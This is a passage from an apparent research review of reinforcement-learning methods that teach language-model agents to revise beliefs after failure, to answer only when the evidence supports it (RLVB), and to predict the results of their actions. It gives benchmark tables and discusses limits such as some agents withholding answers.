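| 256 | 20 | 51 | 18 | 23 |

Every row has the same number of winning switches, but large groups put many of them together, where the extra ones add almost nothing. The real runs followed this pattern. With the most frequent switch, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

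Each repeat of a puzzle creates a new group. Showing 400 puzzles eight times each instead of once raised the successes with groups of 256 from 1 of 10 to all 10. More training also helped with the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. With four or eight times the usual number of attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it, close to the 15.1 the formula had predicted. The earlier failures were therefore due to too little experience.

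The model usually learned to switch to the other tool on all nine tested rules or on none. In one run, it never tried the other tool on one rule during RL, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure. This is some evidence of transfer, although all nine rules had appeared in the original training games.

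The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and training recipe. A lower learning rate, for instance, raised the number needed two- to threefold. Model size made no detectable difference, but all the models were small.

The researchers also tested single decisions by OLMo-3-7B, a public model with seven billion parameters. After one failure, the fully trained version switched tools 74 per cent of the time when its original association was strong and 95 per cent when it was weak. With the same failure rate and one attempt left, switching after one failure is right only if more than about 14 per cent of the locks have changed. The researchers could not train this model by RL on the puzzles because it won only 60 per cent of ordinary games, and nearly all its losses came from invalid replies.

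### Rewarding decisions that fit the evidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-supported answer. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by using RL with verifiable beliefs (RLVB).

Suppose an agent must find a red cylinder under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. If the agent guesses cup 4, a reward for the final answer gives it full marks half the time. RLVB penalises the guess whether or not it is right, because the evidence does not yet support it.

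The simulator knows every possible answer and what each observation rules out, so it can calculate the exact posterior. A separate program, the teacher, uses this posterior to compare the value of answering now with the value of looking further. It also takes account of how often the agent's answers are right, and asks for more evidence when they are unreliable. If the teacher would choose action $u$ with probability $\pi^*(u\mid b)$ given the posterior $b$, the agent's reward is

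$$R=\log\pi^*(u\mid b).$$

Lifting another cup earns about 0 and guessing earns −7.42, which means the teacher would guess only about once in 1,700 times. The penalty for an unnecessary extra look is very small, so the reward mainly discourages early answers.

Training repeats these steps:

1. The current model plays through tasks in the simulator. At first the teacher replaces half of its actions, then gradually fewer.
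2. At each point in a task, the model produces several alternative turns. Each contains a line stating which answers it considers possible, followed by an action.
3. The simulator calculates the posterior and scores each action.
4. Training makes a turn more likely if its score is above the average of the others, and less likely if it is below.

If two of four turns lift a cup and the other two guess, each lift scores 4.95 above the average of the other three turns, and each guess scores 4.95 below it.

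The method's name may be misleading, because the reward depends on the simulator's belief, not on the belief the agent states. Training still affects the stated belief, since it makes the whole turn more or less likely. Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding the stated belief. Adding this reward to the one for actions did not raise accuracy, and using it alone left accuracy no better than the untrained model's.

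The researchers trained three models that accept both text and images, with four to eight billion parameters. HiddenGames contains new games of the kinds used in training. The other two benchmarks were absent from training: Pro-Worlds shows a large picture through a small window, and RoboQuest sets search tasks in simulated kitchens. Averaged over the three models, the percentages of correct answers were:

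| Method | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 25 | 17 | 35 |
| Untrained, states its belief | 29 | 21 | 38 |
| Imitates the teacher's winning games | 28 | 17 | 38 |
| GRPO, reward for the final answer | 27 | 15 | 32 |
| RL with a judge that knows the answer | 31 | 20 | 49 |
| RLVB | 39 | 30 | 59 |

The paper's headline result is that RLVB raises accuracy by 17.1 percentage points over models that act without stating a belief. Asking an untrained model to state a belief raises accuracy by 3.8 points, so RLVB's gain over that version is about 13 points. That gain is still large and extends to both unfamiliar benchmarks.

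When the evidence was insufficient and their stated belief still listed several answers, the untrained models answered anyway on 3 to 68 per cent of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After RLVB, the range fell to 0.1 to 2.2 per cent.

RLVB did not consistently make the stated beliefs more accurate, and the agents did not choose more informative actions. On HiddenGames, agents gained 26.7 points of accuracy by answering with more evidence, but lost 8.5 because their answers were less accurate at the same level of evidence. An agent that misreads a picture and becomes sure of the wrong answer will still give that answer. On the three tabletop tasks in HiddenGames, when agents answered wrongly despite having sufficient evidence, they had usually already excluded the right answer from their list.

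RLVB makes strong comparisons, including one with ordinary GRPO, which also scores each sample relative to its group. Its tests on unfamiliar tasks are more demanding than those in the key-and-chest experiment. But the hidden answer stays fixed throughout a task, and in the training tasks each observation is reliable, so correct beliefs only become narrower. The agents learn to wait for enough evidence before answering, without having to give up a belief that was once well supported.

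The researchers report signs of too much caution, though they did not measure needless revision in that sense. RLVB agents gave no answer in 9 to 11 per cent of tasks, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for untrained agents that stated their beliefs. One model kept looking on a third of the HiddenGames turns where the evidence left only one possible answer and the model's own list contained only one answer.

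### Rewarding accurate predictions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains an agent to predict what its actions will do. The agent first acts in an environment, and the researchers record each situation, action and result. It then predicts each result from what came before. It gets a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to the real result and 0 otherwise. A separate model measures closeness by turning both texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. The researchers also leave out most of the easy cases.

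They tested this on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests. The percentages of tasks solved were:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Supervised training on the same predictions | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Reward for predictions | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for completed tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Reward for predictions, then for completed tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

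A control trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting reached just 15.1 and 32.2 per cent, so the gains came from learning to predict. Predictive training also cut invalid tool calls on τ²-Bench from 24.9 to 8.8 per cent, although the reward did not measure them.

This training gives an agent a better model of its environment but does not teach it when to doubt that model. The paper reports no test in which the environment's rules change after training, and it does not measure how often the agent revises its model needlessly. On ALFWorld tasks outside the training distribution, success rose from 79.2 per cent with task rewards alone to 90.1 per cent with both kinds of reward, but those tasks test how the agent handles unfamiliar tasks rather than changed rules.

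A reward of 1 or 0 also gives an agent no reason to express uncertainty. In the key-and-chest puzzle, the key works on the first try 76 per cent of the time, so an agent gets the most reward by always predicting that the chest will open. Training on prediction could still teach the agent to change its mind if the training games included changed locks. After two failures, the key works only 35 per cent of the time, so "nothing" becomes the better prediction.

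It is unclear whether better predictions would help an agent after an unfamiliar change. A clear expectation makes a failure easier to notice, but more practice may make an old rule harder to abandon. In the puzzle world, the small models responded more sharply to each failure when they had seen a rule more often, whereas OLMo-3-7B switched less readily when its original association was stronger. Researchers could test this by changing a rule after predictive training and measuring how soon the agent stops relying on it, and how often it abandons the rule in games where nothing has changed.
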